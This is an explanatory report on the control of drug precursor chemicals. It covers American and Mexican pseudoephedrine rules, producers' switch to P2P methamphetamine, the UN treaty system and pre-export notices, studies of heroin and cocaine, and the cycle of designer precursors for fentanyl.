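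Blemings and Cunningham (2024) compare these costs with the benefits in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*. They think the controls were probably worth their cost at first. Illegal producers later found other ways to supply the market, but people with colds were still subject to the rules and bore the costs every year. Blemings and Cunningham think those continuing costs may have offset much of the early net benefit.

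A made-up example shows how this could happen. If a rule brings benefits worth $100 million in its first year and half as much each year after that, its total benefits will never exceed $200 million. If it also costs patients $10 million a year, its total costs will exceed its total benefits after about twenty years. Its annual costs will exceed its annual benefits much sooner, in the fifth year, when the benefits fall to about $6 million. Nobody has published figures precise enough to show when, or whether, the real controls reached either point.

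Giommoni and colleagues give more weight to the early gains, arguing that even a temporary disruption can prevent substantial harm. A person who avoided an overdose in 1996 still benefited after purity recovered in 1997. Blemings and Cunningham could accept this, since they also count the early gains. They disagree with Giommoni and colleagues mainly about how much weight to give the later costs.

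The case against the controls is stronger for the pharmacy rules than for the wholesale rules. The wholesale rules produced the largest falls in hospital admissions and caused little inconvenience to people with colds. The pharmacy rules caused most of the inconvenience and had little or no measurable effect on use, so their value depends mostly on the laboratories they closed. If Mexican methamphetamine is now so cheap and pure that few Americans would bother to make their own, those laboratories might not come back even without the rules. Oregon and Mississippi accepted some risk of their return at the start of 2022, when both states dropped the prescription requirement and again let pharmacies sell pseudoephedrine over the counter to customers with identification.

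## Mexico's pseudoephedrine ban and the change of production method

By 2006 most of the methamphetamine used in the United States came from Mexico, so Mexican rules on precursors could affect American users more than American rules did. Mexico began restricting pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, and in 2008 it became the first country in North America to ban imports of both pseudoephedrine and ephedrine. Supply fell for a time, but producers then switched to another precursor, phenyl-2-propanone (P2P). By 2012 the methamphetamine sold in the United States was purer than before the ban.

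### From import cuts to a ban

James Cunningham's team used interrupted time series, as in its American studies, to measure changes after each step. The table gives the results as Giommoni and colleagues list them. An exhibit is a drug sample submitted to a government laboratory as evidence. D-methamphetamine is the stronger of methamphetamine's two forms.

| Step | Treatment admissions, Mexico | Voluntary treatment admissions, Texas | Exhibits of d-methamphetamine, mainland United States |
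|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005: first tightening of precursor controls | no figure | no figure | down 62% |
| November 2005: import controls | down 12% | down 11% | down 40.5% |
| February 2006: limits on distribution | no figure | no figure | no effect |
| 2007: closure of a diverting company | down 56% | down 48% | down 27% |
| September 2007: prescription rule | no effect | no effect | no effect |
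| 2008: ban | down 15% | no effect | no effect |

Admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol did not fall at the same times, so a general cut in treatment places is an unlikely explanation.

The authorities suspected the company of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010). At the American retail limit of 3.6 grams a day, that is more than 15 million purchases. The head of the company fled Mexico, and American authorities later arrested him. As in California in 1995, closing a large supplier was followed by a much bigger fall in treatment admissions than most of the rules produced, but this fall lasted only until 2008.

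American surveys showed a longer-lasting effect. After the closure, the share of people who reported using methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35 percent, and the share who reported using it in the past month fell by 45 percent. Use had recovered only partly when the data ended in 2014. The drug was plentiful again by then, so something besides the closure seven years earlier probably helped keep use down.

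The surveys showed no change after the import controls of November 2005, although exhibits of d-methamphetamine fell more after those controls than after the closure. Perhaps buyers in 2005 accepted a weaker product, while in 2007 there was less methamphetamine of any kind.

The ban may have had little effect because the earlier steps had already achieved most of what it could. The US Department of Justice reported that Mexican production fell in 2007 and early 2008 because of precursor restrictions. A ban would not have affected producers who had already stopped using pseudoephedrine. The study of treatment admissions also ended in 2009, too soon to test the ban fully. The finding that the ban did not affect exhibits is firmer, because those data run to April 2011.

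### A weaker drug, and how chemists traced it

Methamphetamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and the d-form is a much stronger stimulant than the l-form. Production from pseudoephedrine gives only the d-form, while production from P2P gives equal amounts of both. Oulton (2025), DEA's head of forensics, told the US Sentencing Commission in *Statement of Scott Oulton* that illegal producers had no practical way to remove the weaker form in the 1980s, when P2P was the usual starting point. They switched to pseudoephedrine in the 1990s and returned to P2P when pseudoephedrine became hard to get.

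Mexican producers were therefore reviving an old method, which may have declined because of an earlier control. The United States scheduled P2P in 1980, and according to the drug policy magazine Filter, this pushed the market towards pseudoephedrine. If so, controls on each precursor led producers to switch to the other.

A purity test alone would not have detected the drop in potency. Purity is the share of a sample that is methamphetamine of either form. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2020) defines potency by how much of the d-form the sample contains. An uncut sample with equal amounts of both forms is 100 percent pure but has half the d-form of an uncut sample made from pseudoephedrine.

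The presence of the l-form in a sample also pointed to P2P, since pseudoephedrine does not produce it. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) used monthly exhibits of each type from January 2000 to April 2011. Samples with unequal amounts of the two forms made up about 4 percent of methamphetamine exhibits before Mexico's controls and about 37 percent in 2010. Exhibits of d-methamphetamine dropped sharply, then partly recovered in the western United States but hardly at all in the centre and South. Heroin, cocaine and marijuana exhibits were mostly unaffected.

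Giommoni and colleagues describe the 62 percent fall as a fall in "seizures" in their text but as a percentage of exhibits in their table. The original study examined exhibits. A single exhibit can come from a truckload or a street purchase, so the figure does not measure a fall in the weight of drugs seized.

Producers later found ways to turn the weaker l-form into the stronger d-form, and the l-form almost disappeared from seized drugs. DEA chemists can still identify P2P from other traces in a sample. Their Methamphetamine Profiling Program found that 98.4 percent of the 706 samples it examined from 2023 were made with P2P, according to DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025). The *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report* gives 97.9 percent of 486 samples for 2024. In both years potency matched purity, which means nearly all the methamphetamine was in the d-form.

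DEA warns that the samples the programme selects may not represent the whole supply. The programme takes only samples that are at least 10 percent pure, which excludes most methamphetamine pills, whose purity averages less than 5 percent. But the P2P share is so high that the selection probably did not change the main result for crystal methamphetamine.

The date of the changeover is less certain. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* states that P2P accounted for most of the American supply by 2010, when mixed-form samples were still only 37 percent of exhibits. Both can be true if some producers had already learned to remove the l-form, because a simple count of forms would not have distinguished their product from methamphetamine made with pseudoephedrine.

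### Price, purity and deaths since the ban

The shortage ended within about two years of the ban. In a May 2010 presentation in Washington, David Cortes of Mexico's health regulator said that organized crime had turned to substances other than ephedrine and pseudoephedrine (Cortes 2010, *Health-Sector Regulation of Chemical Substances Currently Used to Manufacture Methamphetamines in Mexico*). That month American intelligence analysts completed an assessment that described methamphetamine availability as "high and increasing" because Mexican cartels had got around the ban. The Obama administration held the assessment back for fear of offending Mexico, according to press reports summarized in *Report on Mexican Meth Delayed*.

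Purity soon passed its earlier level. Around 2006, the median purity of methamphetamine in the mainland United States was between 65 and 80 percent, according to a study that Giommoni and colleagues summarize. DEA figures cited by the risk analysis firm RANE (2019) show purity rising from 87.9 percent in January 2012 to 93.2 percent in March 2017, while the price fell from $81 to $70 a gram, not adjusted for inflation. The comparison with prices before the ban is less exact, but *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes the Mexican drug as cheaper and purer than the American-made methamphetamine users could get before.

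Oulton contrasts today's average purity of 96 percent in crystal seizures with 37 percent in the early 1990s. This comparison overstates the change over the whole period, because the early 1990s followed the shortage that the 1989 rule caused, and purity was high again by early 1995.

The methamphetamine that users get is not always as pure as what DEA seizes. *Purity of consumer-level methamphetamine samples and methamphetamine-adulteration of other drugs* reports on samples that people brought to a drug-checking service in Los Angeles in 2023 and 2024. The 68 samples with a purity measurement averaged 58 percent and ranged from 0.1 to 96 percent. The researchers did not count the salt part of the crystal as methamphetamine, which probably explains some of the gap between these samples and DEA's. Dealers' cutting agents may explain more.

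American authorities seized 79,070 kilograms of methamphetamine at the southwest border in 2024, according to DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025), compared with the 2,320 kilograms that DEA recorded there in 2004. The two counts may not cover the same agencies, and border policing has changed, but neither is likely to explain a 34-fold difference. DEA's own seizures across the country fell by 27 percent in 2024, but purity stayed near 95 percent, so the fall does not seem to reflect a shortage. Worldwide seizures reached a record, according to AsiaOne's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (2026).

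American methamphetamine production has almost ended. Police found 34 illegal laboratories in 2024, down from 116 in 2022. Oulton attributes the decline to precursor rules, enforcement and competition from Mexico.

Overdose deaths involving psychostimulants, mostly methamphetamine, rose 625 percent between 2012 and 2019. They reached 36,251 in 2023, then fell to 30,023 in the year to October 2024. Methamphetamine's strength and price account for only part of these changes. About one in eight methamphetamine samples in American crime laboratories also contains fentanyl, the opioid behind most overdose deaths. Deaths from synthetic opioids fell 33 percent over the same twelve months.

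Mexico has lost its early gains too. *Feasibility, acceptability, and perceived usefulness of a community-evidence-based harm reduction intervention* reports that 62,678 people there sought treatment for using amphetamine-type stimulants in 2021, 2.7 times as many as in 2018. Mendoza (2026), in *Crecen estragos por las metanfetaminas en México*, cites United Nations figures that treatment for methamphetamine disorders rose 25-fold between 2015 and 2023. More places in clinics may explain part of that rise, but would hardly produce such a large increase alone.

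### Whether the new drug does more harm to the mind

Some people blame P2P methamphetamine for a rise in severe psychosis and confusion among users, and argue that the new product damages the brain in ways the old one did not. If they are right, the controls made each dose more dangerous.

Filter reports that there is no evidence that methamphetamine made from P2P is more or less toxic to the brain than methamphetamine made from ephedrine. The chemistry also gives little reason to expect a difference. A d-methamphetamine molecule is the same whatever its precursor, and producers now remove nearly all of the l-form, which is the weaker stimulant. Any unusual effect would have to come from the remaining impurities. This is possible, since some substances are harmful in small amounts, but nobody has shown it.

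Larger doses are a simpler explanation. Someone who takes the same weight of a drug that is 93 percent pure instead of 70 percent gets a third more methamphetamine, and a lower price lets people take it more often. Heavier use could make psychosis more common without any change in the drug itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the first P2P product may even have reduced the potential harm of much of the American supply because it was less potent, and weaker drugs usually cause less dependence.

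To separate the two explanations, doctors would need to compare patients who had taken similar amounts of each kind. That would be difficult in the United States, where almost all crystal methamphetamine is now made from P2P.

### Whether the controls caused the change

Mexico's controls probably caused the switch to P2P, but the switch began before the 2008 ban. Mixed-form samples rose with the controls that began in 2005. Before then, producers had good reason to keep using pseudoephedrine, because making an equally strong drug from P2P takes more work. Producers elsewhere still use ephedrine and pseudoephedrine where they can get them. According to UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, these remain the most common methamphetamine precursors seized in East and South-East Asia and in Africa.

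The controls are harder to blame for the purer and cheaper drug that followed. They gave producers a reason to solve the problem of the weaker form, and P2P suits large-scale production. But methamphetamine was already about 90 percent pure in 1995, when producers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, so high purity did not depend on the new method. Mexican groups were also expanding before 2005, and the American pharmacy rules had just removed many of their competitors. These groups might have built large laboratories and cut their prices whichever precursor they used. At most, the controls seem to have sped up growth in supply that was already under way.

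Producers can switch in either direction. In 2026 UNODC reported that reliance on P2P chemicals grew between 2014 and 2021. It added that after 2022, as some of these chemicals came under international control, producers in some countries seemed to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These two made up about two thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024.

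That share may overstate the return. The total quantity of precursors seized fell by 85 percent between 2014 and 2024, so a few large seizures could change the proportions. Authorities may also miss designer precursors for P2P that the law does not yet cover. In Mexico, P2P chemicals still dominate seizures, and the ban on imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine may be one reason producers there have not gone back to using them.

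## The United Nations system of precursor control and the evidence from heroin and cocaine

Controls in one country often moved drug production to another. American rules, for example, increased Mexico's share of the methamphetamine market. Governments have tried to prevent this through the 1988 United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent members based in Vienna, monitors how states apply it. Two older UN treaties dealt with the drugs themselves. The 1988 convention was the first of the three to also cover the diversion of precursors, according to INCB (2026).

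### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the convention divides the chemicals it controls into two tables. Table I contains mainly precursors, including ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and P2P. It also contains the main essential chemicals for heroin (acetic anhydride) and cocaine (potassium permanganate), which states moved there from Table II in 2001. Table II contains mostly common acids and solvents, such as hydrochloric acid and acetone. The two tables listed 51 chemicals at the end of 2024, according to INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025).

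For chemicals in either table, states must monitor international trade, provide for the seizure of shipments meant for illegal production, and warn other states about suspicious ones. They must also require traders to label and document their shipments and keep the documents for two years. If an importing state asks, the exporting state must tell it about each shipment of Table I chemicals before the goods leave. By November 2024, 122 governments had made this request, and some had also asked for notice of Table II chemicals.

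The treaty is much vaguer about domestic trade. Each state must take the measures it considers appropriate to monitor manufacture and distribution, so licensing chemical firms is optional.

Article 12 also exempts pharmaceutical preparations. American methamphetamine producers exploited a similar exemption when they switched from bulk powder to cold tablets. INCB advises governments to control such medicines the same way as the chemicals in them, and reports that seizures of pseudoephedrine preparations are still rising.

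### How states add a chemical

INCB or any state that has joined the convention can propose a chemical for control by notifying the UN Secretary-General, who then asks governments for information and comments. INCB assesses how often illegal producers use the chemical, whether the resulting drug problem is serious enough for international action, what lawful uses the chemical has, and how easily lawful and illegal users could replace it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 states, makes the final decision. At least two thirds of its members, or 36 states, must vote in favour. The control takes effect 180 days after the Secretary-General notifies governments of the decision.

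The formal procedure for controlling the fentanyl precursor 1-boc-4-piperidone took 16 months, even though nobody objected. INCB had published information about the chemical since 2021, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General sent out a questionnaire on 3 August 2023. By 10 November, 61 governments had replied, and all of them supported the proposal or did not object, according to UNODC (2023). The Commission voted on 19 March 2024, and the control took effect more than eight months later, on 3 December.

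National laws may change earlier or later than the treaty requires. In June 2024, the EU controlled 13 stimulant precursors covered by the same vote, six months before it had to. Argentina added three other fentanyl precursors to its list in November 2023, a year after they came under international control.

Votes in the Commission may also become harder to win. INCB reports that the Commission adopted its resolutions by consensus until 2024, when it passed two by vote. In 2025 members asked for votes on every draft resolution. The disputes have mainly concerned cannabis and how to reduce harm to people who use drugs, and have not yet stopped states from agreeing on precursors.

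### One shipment, from notice to objection

Since 2006, governments have exchanged their notices through PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification), an INCB website. A company that wants to export a Table I chemical tells the authority in its own country, which then files a notice on the site listing the exporter, importer, chemical, quantity, expected date and point of entry.

The importing country's authority can then check whether the buyer exists, has any licence it needs and has a plausible use for three tons. For ephedrine, pseudoephedrine, P2P and one precursor of ecstasy, the exporting country can also compare the order with the importing country's estimate of its lawful needs for the year. If the importing authority objects, the exporting authority can suspend or stop the shipment. But the treaty requires the exporting state only to inform the other state, not to wait for its consent,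 so the goods can leave even if nobody opens the notice.

In March 2025 the system stopped a shipment of three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone. The chemical had been in Table I for only three months, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Before December 2024, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to send a notice, so the new listing is probably why the shipment was stopped.

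INCB estimates that the shipment could have yielded between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. Mishra, in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, converts this into between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, which works out at about two milligrams each. The UN announcement does not identify the countries or who raised the alarm. Nobody has shown that the fentanyl supply fell afterwards, and the buyer may have found another supplier or another chemical.

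The number of objections is a poor measure of how many diversions were prevented. In the year to November 2024, importing countries objected to about 2,750 of some 34,400 notices, or 8 percent. INCB says that most of these objections were administrative and that most of the shipments later went ahead where nobody found evidence of a crime.

A notice can also fail to stop a diversion. France used the system to announce the export of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to Libya. INCB found the order suspicious and held meetings with the countries involved. It concluded that someone had probably diverted the shipment inside the EU.

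### Gaps in the system

PEN Online handled more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to Mishra. This may not be an increase, because INCB counted about as many notices in the year to November 2024. However, INCB also reports that nearly 28,000 shipments were monitored in 2024. It does not explain the difference, which may come from cancelled orders.

According to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), governments had sent about 500,000 notices between the system's start and July 2025, and recipients had viewed 85 percent of them. That leaves about 75,000 unopened. About 170 countries and territories had registered. Most of those that had not were in Africa and Oceania, so a trafficker could name a company there as the importer and expect little scrutiny.

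The estimates of lawful need have similar weaknesses. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one, but more than 45 countries and territories had not kept theirs up to date, and some estimates were over ten years old. Several countries had claimed needs far above what they imported, and such inflated estimates make suspicious orders look normal.

States must also report to INCB each year on seizures and on how traffickers obtained the chemicals. Only 81 of the 191 states party to the convention met the deadline for their 2023 reports. Late reports brought the total to 115, but only 33 governments described methods of diversion or illegal manufacture. Twenty-six states had not reported for at least ten years.

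Even if states used PEN Online better, it would not cover chemicals that never cross a border. Most potassium permanganate is seized in the country it came from, and some cocaine producers make their own. In the Netherlands, thieves stole a tank container of acetic anhydride. Only domestic controls could have stopped these supplies, and they are the part of Article 12 that leaves the most to each state's discretion.

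The biggest gap is the number of chemicals outside the tables. Governments report seizures and suspicious shipments to each other through a second INCB platform, the Precursors Incident Communication System. In the year to November 2024 they reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances, of which only 18 were in Table I or Table II. Producers may have turned to the other 129 because the treaty does not cover them, though some are ordinary supplies that producers would have needed anyway.

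According to the United Nations (2025), INCB credits this second platform with preventing the diversion of nearly 2,600 tons and 500,000 litres of chemicals in 2024. This is far more than the three tons stopped in March 2025, but weight is a poor guide to importance, because a few tons of a fentanyl precursor can matter more than a thousand tons of a solvent that producers can buy almost anywhere.

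### The watch list

INCB also keeps a watch list, formally called the limited international special surveillance list, of chemicals outside the tables. The list covers those with substantial evidence of use in illegal drug production. For some of them, it also covers a defined group of close chemical relatives, so that a small change to the molecule does not take a product off the list.

The watch list recommends steps that authorities and companies can take, but it creates no treaty duties. It also marks chemicals with no known lawful use, for which any order is suspicious. INCB shares the list with national authorities, which pass it on to industry. Limiting who sees it makes sense, because a list of substitutes would also help drug producers.

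INCB can update the list without a vote or a 180-day wait. In 2024 it added a section on precursors of recently controlled drugs and another on cutting agents, the substances that dealers mix into drugs. By July 2025 it had also added precursors of nitazenes, a group of strong synthetic opioids.

The incident reports give a rough measure of how much the watch list helps. Of the 147 substances reported, 38 were on the list and 76 were other unscheduled chemicals, not counting cutting agents. The list therefore tripled the number of reported substances that INCB had singled out, from 18 to 56, but still missed about half. It may cover a larger share of the trade than this suggests, because each chemical is counted once, however often it appeared.

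Since October 2022, governments have been able to send voluntary notices about unlisted chemicals through a separate service, PEN Online Light. Exporters in 15 countries had sent almost 1,700 by November 2024, and importing countries had objected to about 13 percent. Most objections concerned common industrial chemicals such as caustic soda and acetic acid.

An authority's powers over an unlisted chemical depend on its national law. INCB knows of about 50 countries that control at least one such chemical, but 66 governments have reported seizing such chemicals. Traffickers can send their orders through countries with weaker rules, which is the problem the treaty was supposed to solve.

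### Heroin and cocaine after the American rules

Figures on notices and seizures cannot show whether drugs became scarcer. The best evidence on essential chemicals comes from the United States, where James Cunningham's team used interrupted time series to study the effects of federal rules. The 1989 act that cut the methamphetamine supply also covered acetic anhydride and potassium permanganate. Later rules added acids, another solvent and sodium permanganate, a direct substitute for potassium permanganate. The table shows the results as Giommoni and colleagues list them.

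| Rule | Drug | Price | Purity | Seizures | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: acetic anhydride | Heroin | up 93% | down 40% | down 27% | 2 to 5 years |
| 1989: potassium permanganate and solvents | Cocaine | up 36% | down 4% | down 28% | 1 to 2 years |
| 1992: hydrochloric and sulfuric acid | Cocaine | no effect | no effect | down 29% | no figure |
| 1995: methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent | Cocaine | up 25% | no effect | no effect | no figure |
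| 2005: acetic anhydride mixtures | Heroin | no effect | no effect | no effect | none |
| 2006: sodium permanganate | Cocaine | up 100% | down 35% | down 22% | at least 5 years |

A shortage should normally affect more than one of these measures. The 1992 and 1995 rules each changed only one, so their effects are weak evidence of scarcity. Hydrochloric and sulfuric acid have many suppliers, and the 1995 rule covered only large transactions with certain countries in the Americas.

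The 1989 results are more convincing because methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine all became scarcer at once. But in August 1989, three months before the American law took effect, Colombia began a crackdown on the Medellín cartel after gunmen killed a leading presidential candidate. That crackdown could have raised cocaine prices even without the chemical rules.

The crackdown does not explain what happened to heroin. The researchers say that American heroin then came mainly from Mexico and Southeast Asia, and they think the law reduced production in both. This is more plausible for Mexico, because laboratories in Southeast Asia could buy acetic anhydride from countries that the American law did not reach. If the law caused the shortage, Mexican heroin should have become scarcer than Asian heroin. Researchers could test this by studying the two separately. The heroin study also had no comparison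 drug, and it is the only one on heroin among the 26 studies in the review.

The 2006 rule had by far the largest reported effect on cocaine. In surveys, the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 percent, and the share who had used it in the past month fell by 29 percent. A separate team found fewer cocaine-related hospital stays among mothers and newborns. None of these measures had recovered much when the data ended, five to eight years after the rule.

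The price and use figures are consistent with each other. If the doubling in price caused the whole fall in past-year use, each 10 percent rise in price reduced the number of users by about 5 percent, which is plausible. Cocaine probably became scarcer in the United States, but the figures do not show that the chemical rule caused this.

### Caulkins's doubt

The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins asked in the title of a 2015 commentary whether the cocaine result was a "miracle from a black box." According to Giommoni, Caulkins thought the study was either the most significant drug policy paper of the century or wrong.

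The result is surprising because the rule was mild. It required distributors of sodium permanganate to register with the DEA and keep records of domestic sales of at least 55 kilograms and international sales of at least 500 kilograms, but it did not ban the chemical. The researchers observed the rule and American cocaine users, but did not measure how much sodium permanganate Colombian laboratories received before or after the rule.

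Some evidence supports the missing link. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s, just before the rule. If cocaine producers were buying much of the extra supply, a rule that made sellers identify their customers could have cut them off. Researchers could test this with export records. If it is right, shipments to South America, or to countries that resold there, should have dropped sharply after December 2006.

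The timing is harder to explain. Radiocarbon tests on seized cocaine suggest that coca takes 18 to 24 months to get from the field to an American street. Part of that delay comes before the laboratory stage, but even a lag of six to twelve months would be a problem for a study that finds an immediate effect. The researchers replied that laboratories kept no stockpiles of the chemical. A lack of stockpiles would explain an immediate fall in production, but not why dealers in New York ran short while cocaine made earlier was still on its way.

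Traders might have anticipated the shortage. A wholesaler who expects the next shipment to be late or expensive has a reason to raise prices and dilute existing stock immediately. This could make the study's timing plausible, but only if American wholesalers learned quickly of a chemical shortage in Colombian laboratories, and nobody has shown that they did. The 1989 results raise the same problem, since heroin and cocaine from abroad seemed to be affected about as quickly as methamphetamine made in California.

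A shortage of sodium permanganate alone would also probably not have held cocaine producers back for five years or more. Methamphetamine producers recovered within about 18 months of the 1995 closure of two suppliers. Cocaine producers had several ways to replace sodium permanganate, including diverting potassium permanganate within their own countries or making it themselves. Cocaine use could stay low after the shortage ended, because people who did not start using in 2007 may never have started, but that would not keep purity down.

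### What else changed in the cocaine trade

The rule coincided with two major campaigns against traffickers. Colombia began its campaign against laboratories and traffickers after Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006, and the number of laboratories it shut down rose by 26 percent between 2006 and 2009. In December 2006, the same month as the American rule, Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, sent the army against the cartels that carried most of the cocaine into the United States.

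Either campaign could have caused a shortage that lasted for years. Both also fit the timing better than the chemical rule does, since seizures on the way to the United States reduce supply there much sooner than a problem in a Colombian laboratory does. The time series cannot separate the campaigns' effects from those of the rule. Heroin and marijuana use did not change, which makes a general decline in drug use a less likely explanation, but a campaign aimed mainly at cocaine would produce the same pattern.

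Caulkins suggested repeating the analysis in other countries. If Colombian laboratories were short of permanganate, cocaine should have become scarcer in Europe as well as in the United States. If the cause was fighting along the Mexican route, Europe should have had as much cocaine as before, or more. The review by Giommoni and colleagues covers 26 studies, but the three on cocaine are all American, so none makes this comparison.

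A shortage in Europe would not prove that the rule worked, because Santos's campaign in Colombia would also have reduced supplies to Europe. Cocaine from Peru and Bolivia would be a better test, because producers there also needed permanganate but the campaign did not cover those countries. If Peruvian cocaine became weaker and more expensive at the same time as Colombian cocaine, the chemical rule would be a more likely cause.

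Giommoni thinks the researchers must answer these objections before other specialists can rely on the cocaine and heroin results, but does not claim the results are wrong. In their later review, Giommoni and colleagues judge both the 1989 and 2006 rules effective. The review adds no new data on the Colombian or Mexican campaigns, so the reason for caution about the 2006 rule remains. The case for the 1989 rule is stronger, mainly because of its effect on methamphetamine.

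Whatever limited the cocaine supply after 2006 no longer does. The UN Information Service calls cocaine South America's fastest-growing illegal drug market and reports that rising production is feeding new markets in Asia and Africa. Potassium permanganate has been in Table I throughout that growth.

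## Fentanyl precursors and chemicals made to avoid the schedules

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid up to 100 times as potent as morphine. Cocaine and heroin begin with a crop, but illegal producers can make fentanyl entirely from chemicals, so precursor controls could in principle stop it at the source. Since 2017, countries have placed seven of its precursors under international control. American deaths from fentanyl peaked in 2023 and fell by about half over the next two years, but researchers disagree about whether a precursor shortage caused the decline.

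### Small quantities and many possible chemicals

Customs officers have to find small amounts of fentanyl precursors in a large legal trade. INCB's pre-export system tracked 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres of controlled chemicals in 2024. In March 2025, the system helped to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, which could have made hundreds of millions of lethal doses but equalled only about one ten-thousandth of the tonnage tracked in 2024.

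Producers can also choose among different chemicals. Health Canada's *New and Emerging Drug Threats in Canada* (2025) describes several main ways to make fentanyl, each with its own precursors, so controlling the precursors for one leaves the others open. The department's laboratories test samples from police and health officials. Three of the five fentanyl precursors the laboratories found most often between 2019 and 2024 are now in the UN tables, and the other two are industrial chemicals that the tables do not cover.

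### Seven listings and China's controls

The table shows the international listings, with the chemicals' names as INCB gives them, alongside China's main measures.

| Date | Who acted | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | UN commission | N-phenethyl-4-piperidone (NPP) and 4-anilino-N-phenethylpiperidine (ANPP) |
| May 2019 | China | All fentanyl-type drugs, as a class |
| 2022 | UN commission | N-phenyl-4-piperidinamine (4-AP), its 1-boc form (1-boc-4-AP) and norfentanyl |
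| Late 2023 onwards | China | Suppliers and online advertisements, through warnings, removals and closures |
| September 2024 | China | Families of chemicals related to controlled precursors |
| 2024 | UN commission | 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone |
| October 2025 | China, by agreement with the United States | Further limits on fentanyl-related exports |

China's 2019 rule applied to the drug itself, banning anyone without a special licence from making, selling or exporting any fentanyl-type drug. Producers could therefore no longer escape the law by altering the molecule slightly. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that customs seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from more than 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019. Some of that fall may have come before the ban, since the comparison starts two years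 earlier.

Mexican groups then began making fentanyl from precursors they bought in China. Health Canada says that traffickers in Canada made a similar change from 2019, importing precursors instead of the finished drug. Between 2018 and 2024, Canadian authorities found 52 sites linked to illegal fentanyl production, 35 of which were laboratories that made the drug from chemicals. China's ban on the finished drug had shifted production to North America, which made precursors a more important target.

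### The designer precursor cycle

When governments list a precursor, producers often replace it with a designer precursor. Police or customs officers seize the new chemical, a laboratory identifies it, and governments begin the procedure to list it. By the time the listing takes effect, producers may already have another replacement.

The longest record of this cycle comes from amphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy), the main synthetic stimulants made in Europe. BMK is another name for P2P, and PMK is the equivalent precursor for MDMA. INCB classes every chemical in the table below as a designer precursor with no known lawful use.

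| Drug | Chemical | Year of UN listing | Time since the previous listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine and methamphetamine | APAAN | 2014 | |
| Amphetamine and methamphetamine | APAA | 2019 | 5 years |
| Amphetamine and methamphetamine | MAPA | 2020 | 1 year |
| Amphetamine and methamphetamine | BMK methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters | 2024 | 4 years |
| MDMA | PMK glycidic acid and PMK methyl glycidate | 2019 | |
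| MDMA | Seven more PMK esters | 2024 | 5 years |

Producers needed less time to switch than these gaps suggest, because a chemical normally has to be in illegal use before states can list it. States listed MAPA only a year after APAA. If the listing process took about 16 months, as it did for 1-boc-4-piperidone, officials were already preparing to list MAPA when the control on APAA took effect, and some producers had evidently found MAPA by then.

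A simple calculation shows how much the speed of listing matters. Suppose the authorities take d months to notice a new chemical and p months to list it, and producers then need s months to find a replacement. The share of the time in which producers have an unlisted chemical to use is

U = (d + p) / (d + p + s)

If d is 8 months, p is 16 and s is 6, producers have an unlisted chemical 80 percent of the time. Cutting the procedure, p, to 4 months lowers that share, U, to 67 percent. But if producers always have the next chemical ready, s is zero and U stays at 100 percent however fast officials work.

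### Listing whole families

Governments can make replacements harder to find by listing closely related chemicals before anyone uses them. The UN commission first did this in March 2024, when it added 16 stimulant precursors at once. Every member voted to add the esters in this group (close variants of the same molecule), although the European Commission notes that most of them had never been seized and so did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of illegal use.

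The UN controls a family of chemicals through a closed list, so a producer who comes up with a variant that is not among the 16 is still outside the treaty. Canada named its first six fentanyl precursor entries in 2016, then adopted open-ended controls in May 2019 by adding the "analogues, salts and derivatives" of ANPP, norfentanyl and a related chemical, benzylfentanyl. This means a new variant can be illegal from the day someone makes it, but a chemical company may not know whether a court would consider its product an analogue.

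Listing precursors together with their derivatives and analogues did not stop Canadian producers from switching to other chemicals. Health Canada reports that the number and range of precursors in its samples have grown rapidly since 2020, and it attributes this partly to the new controls. The samples may not represent the whole market, because they depend on what the police seize and submit. Canada has since added 4-piperidone and 4-AP in the same way. Such a listing covers only chemicals that resemble the one it names, so fentanyl producers can still switch to a different starting chemical.

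The United States, Mexico, Argentina and China have also adopted forms of family listing, but EU law still lists chemicals one at a time. According to EUDA, eight of the nine precursors that came under EU control in September 2026 are used to make just four stimulants, all synthetic cathinones.

### Banning chemicals without a lawful use

Ordinary precursor rules are meant to separate legitimate buyers from illicit ones. Only a few researchers have a legitimate use for a designer precursor, so a government can ban it at almost no cost to industry.

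The European Commission's 2025 proposal for new precursor rules would create a separate category for these chemicals, with an exception for research and innovation. EU law currently places no binding duties on companies that trade in unlisted precursors, and it leaves member states to decide whether their authorities can seize suspicious shipments. eucrim's *Fight against Drugs* reports that the proposal would also ban certain designer precursors, speed up the control of new ones and require authorities to report large seizures in real time.

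The Commission proposed these stricter rules together with simpler ones for lawful trade, which involved about 4,000 active licences and registrations in 2023. It wants to merge the EU's two precursor laws and replace some paperwork with an electronic system. The plan was still a proposal in June 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

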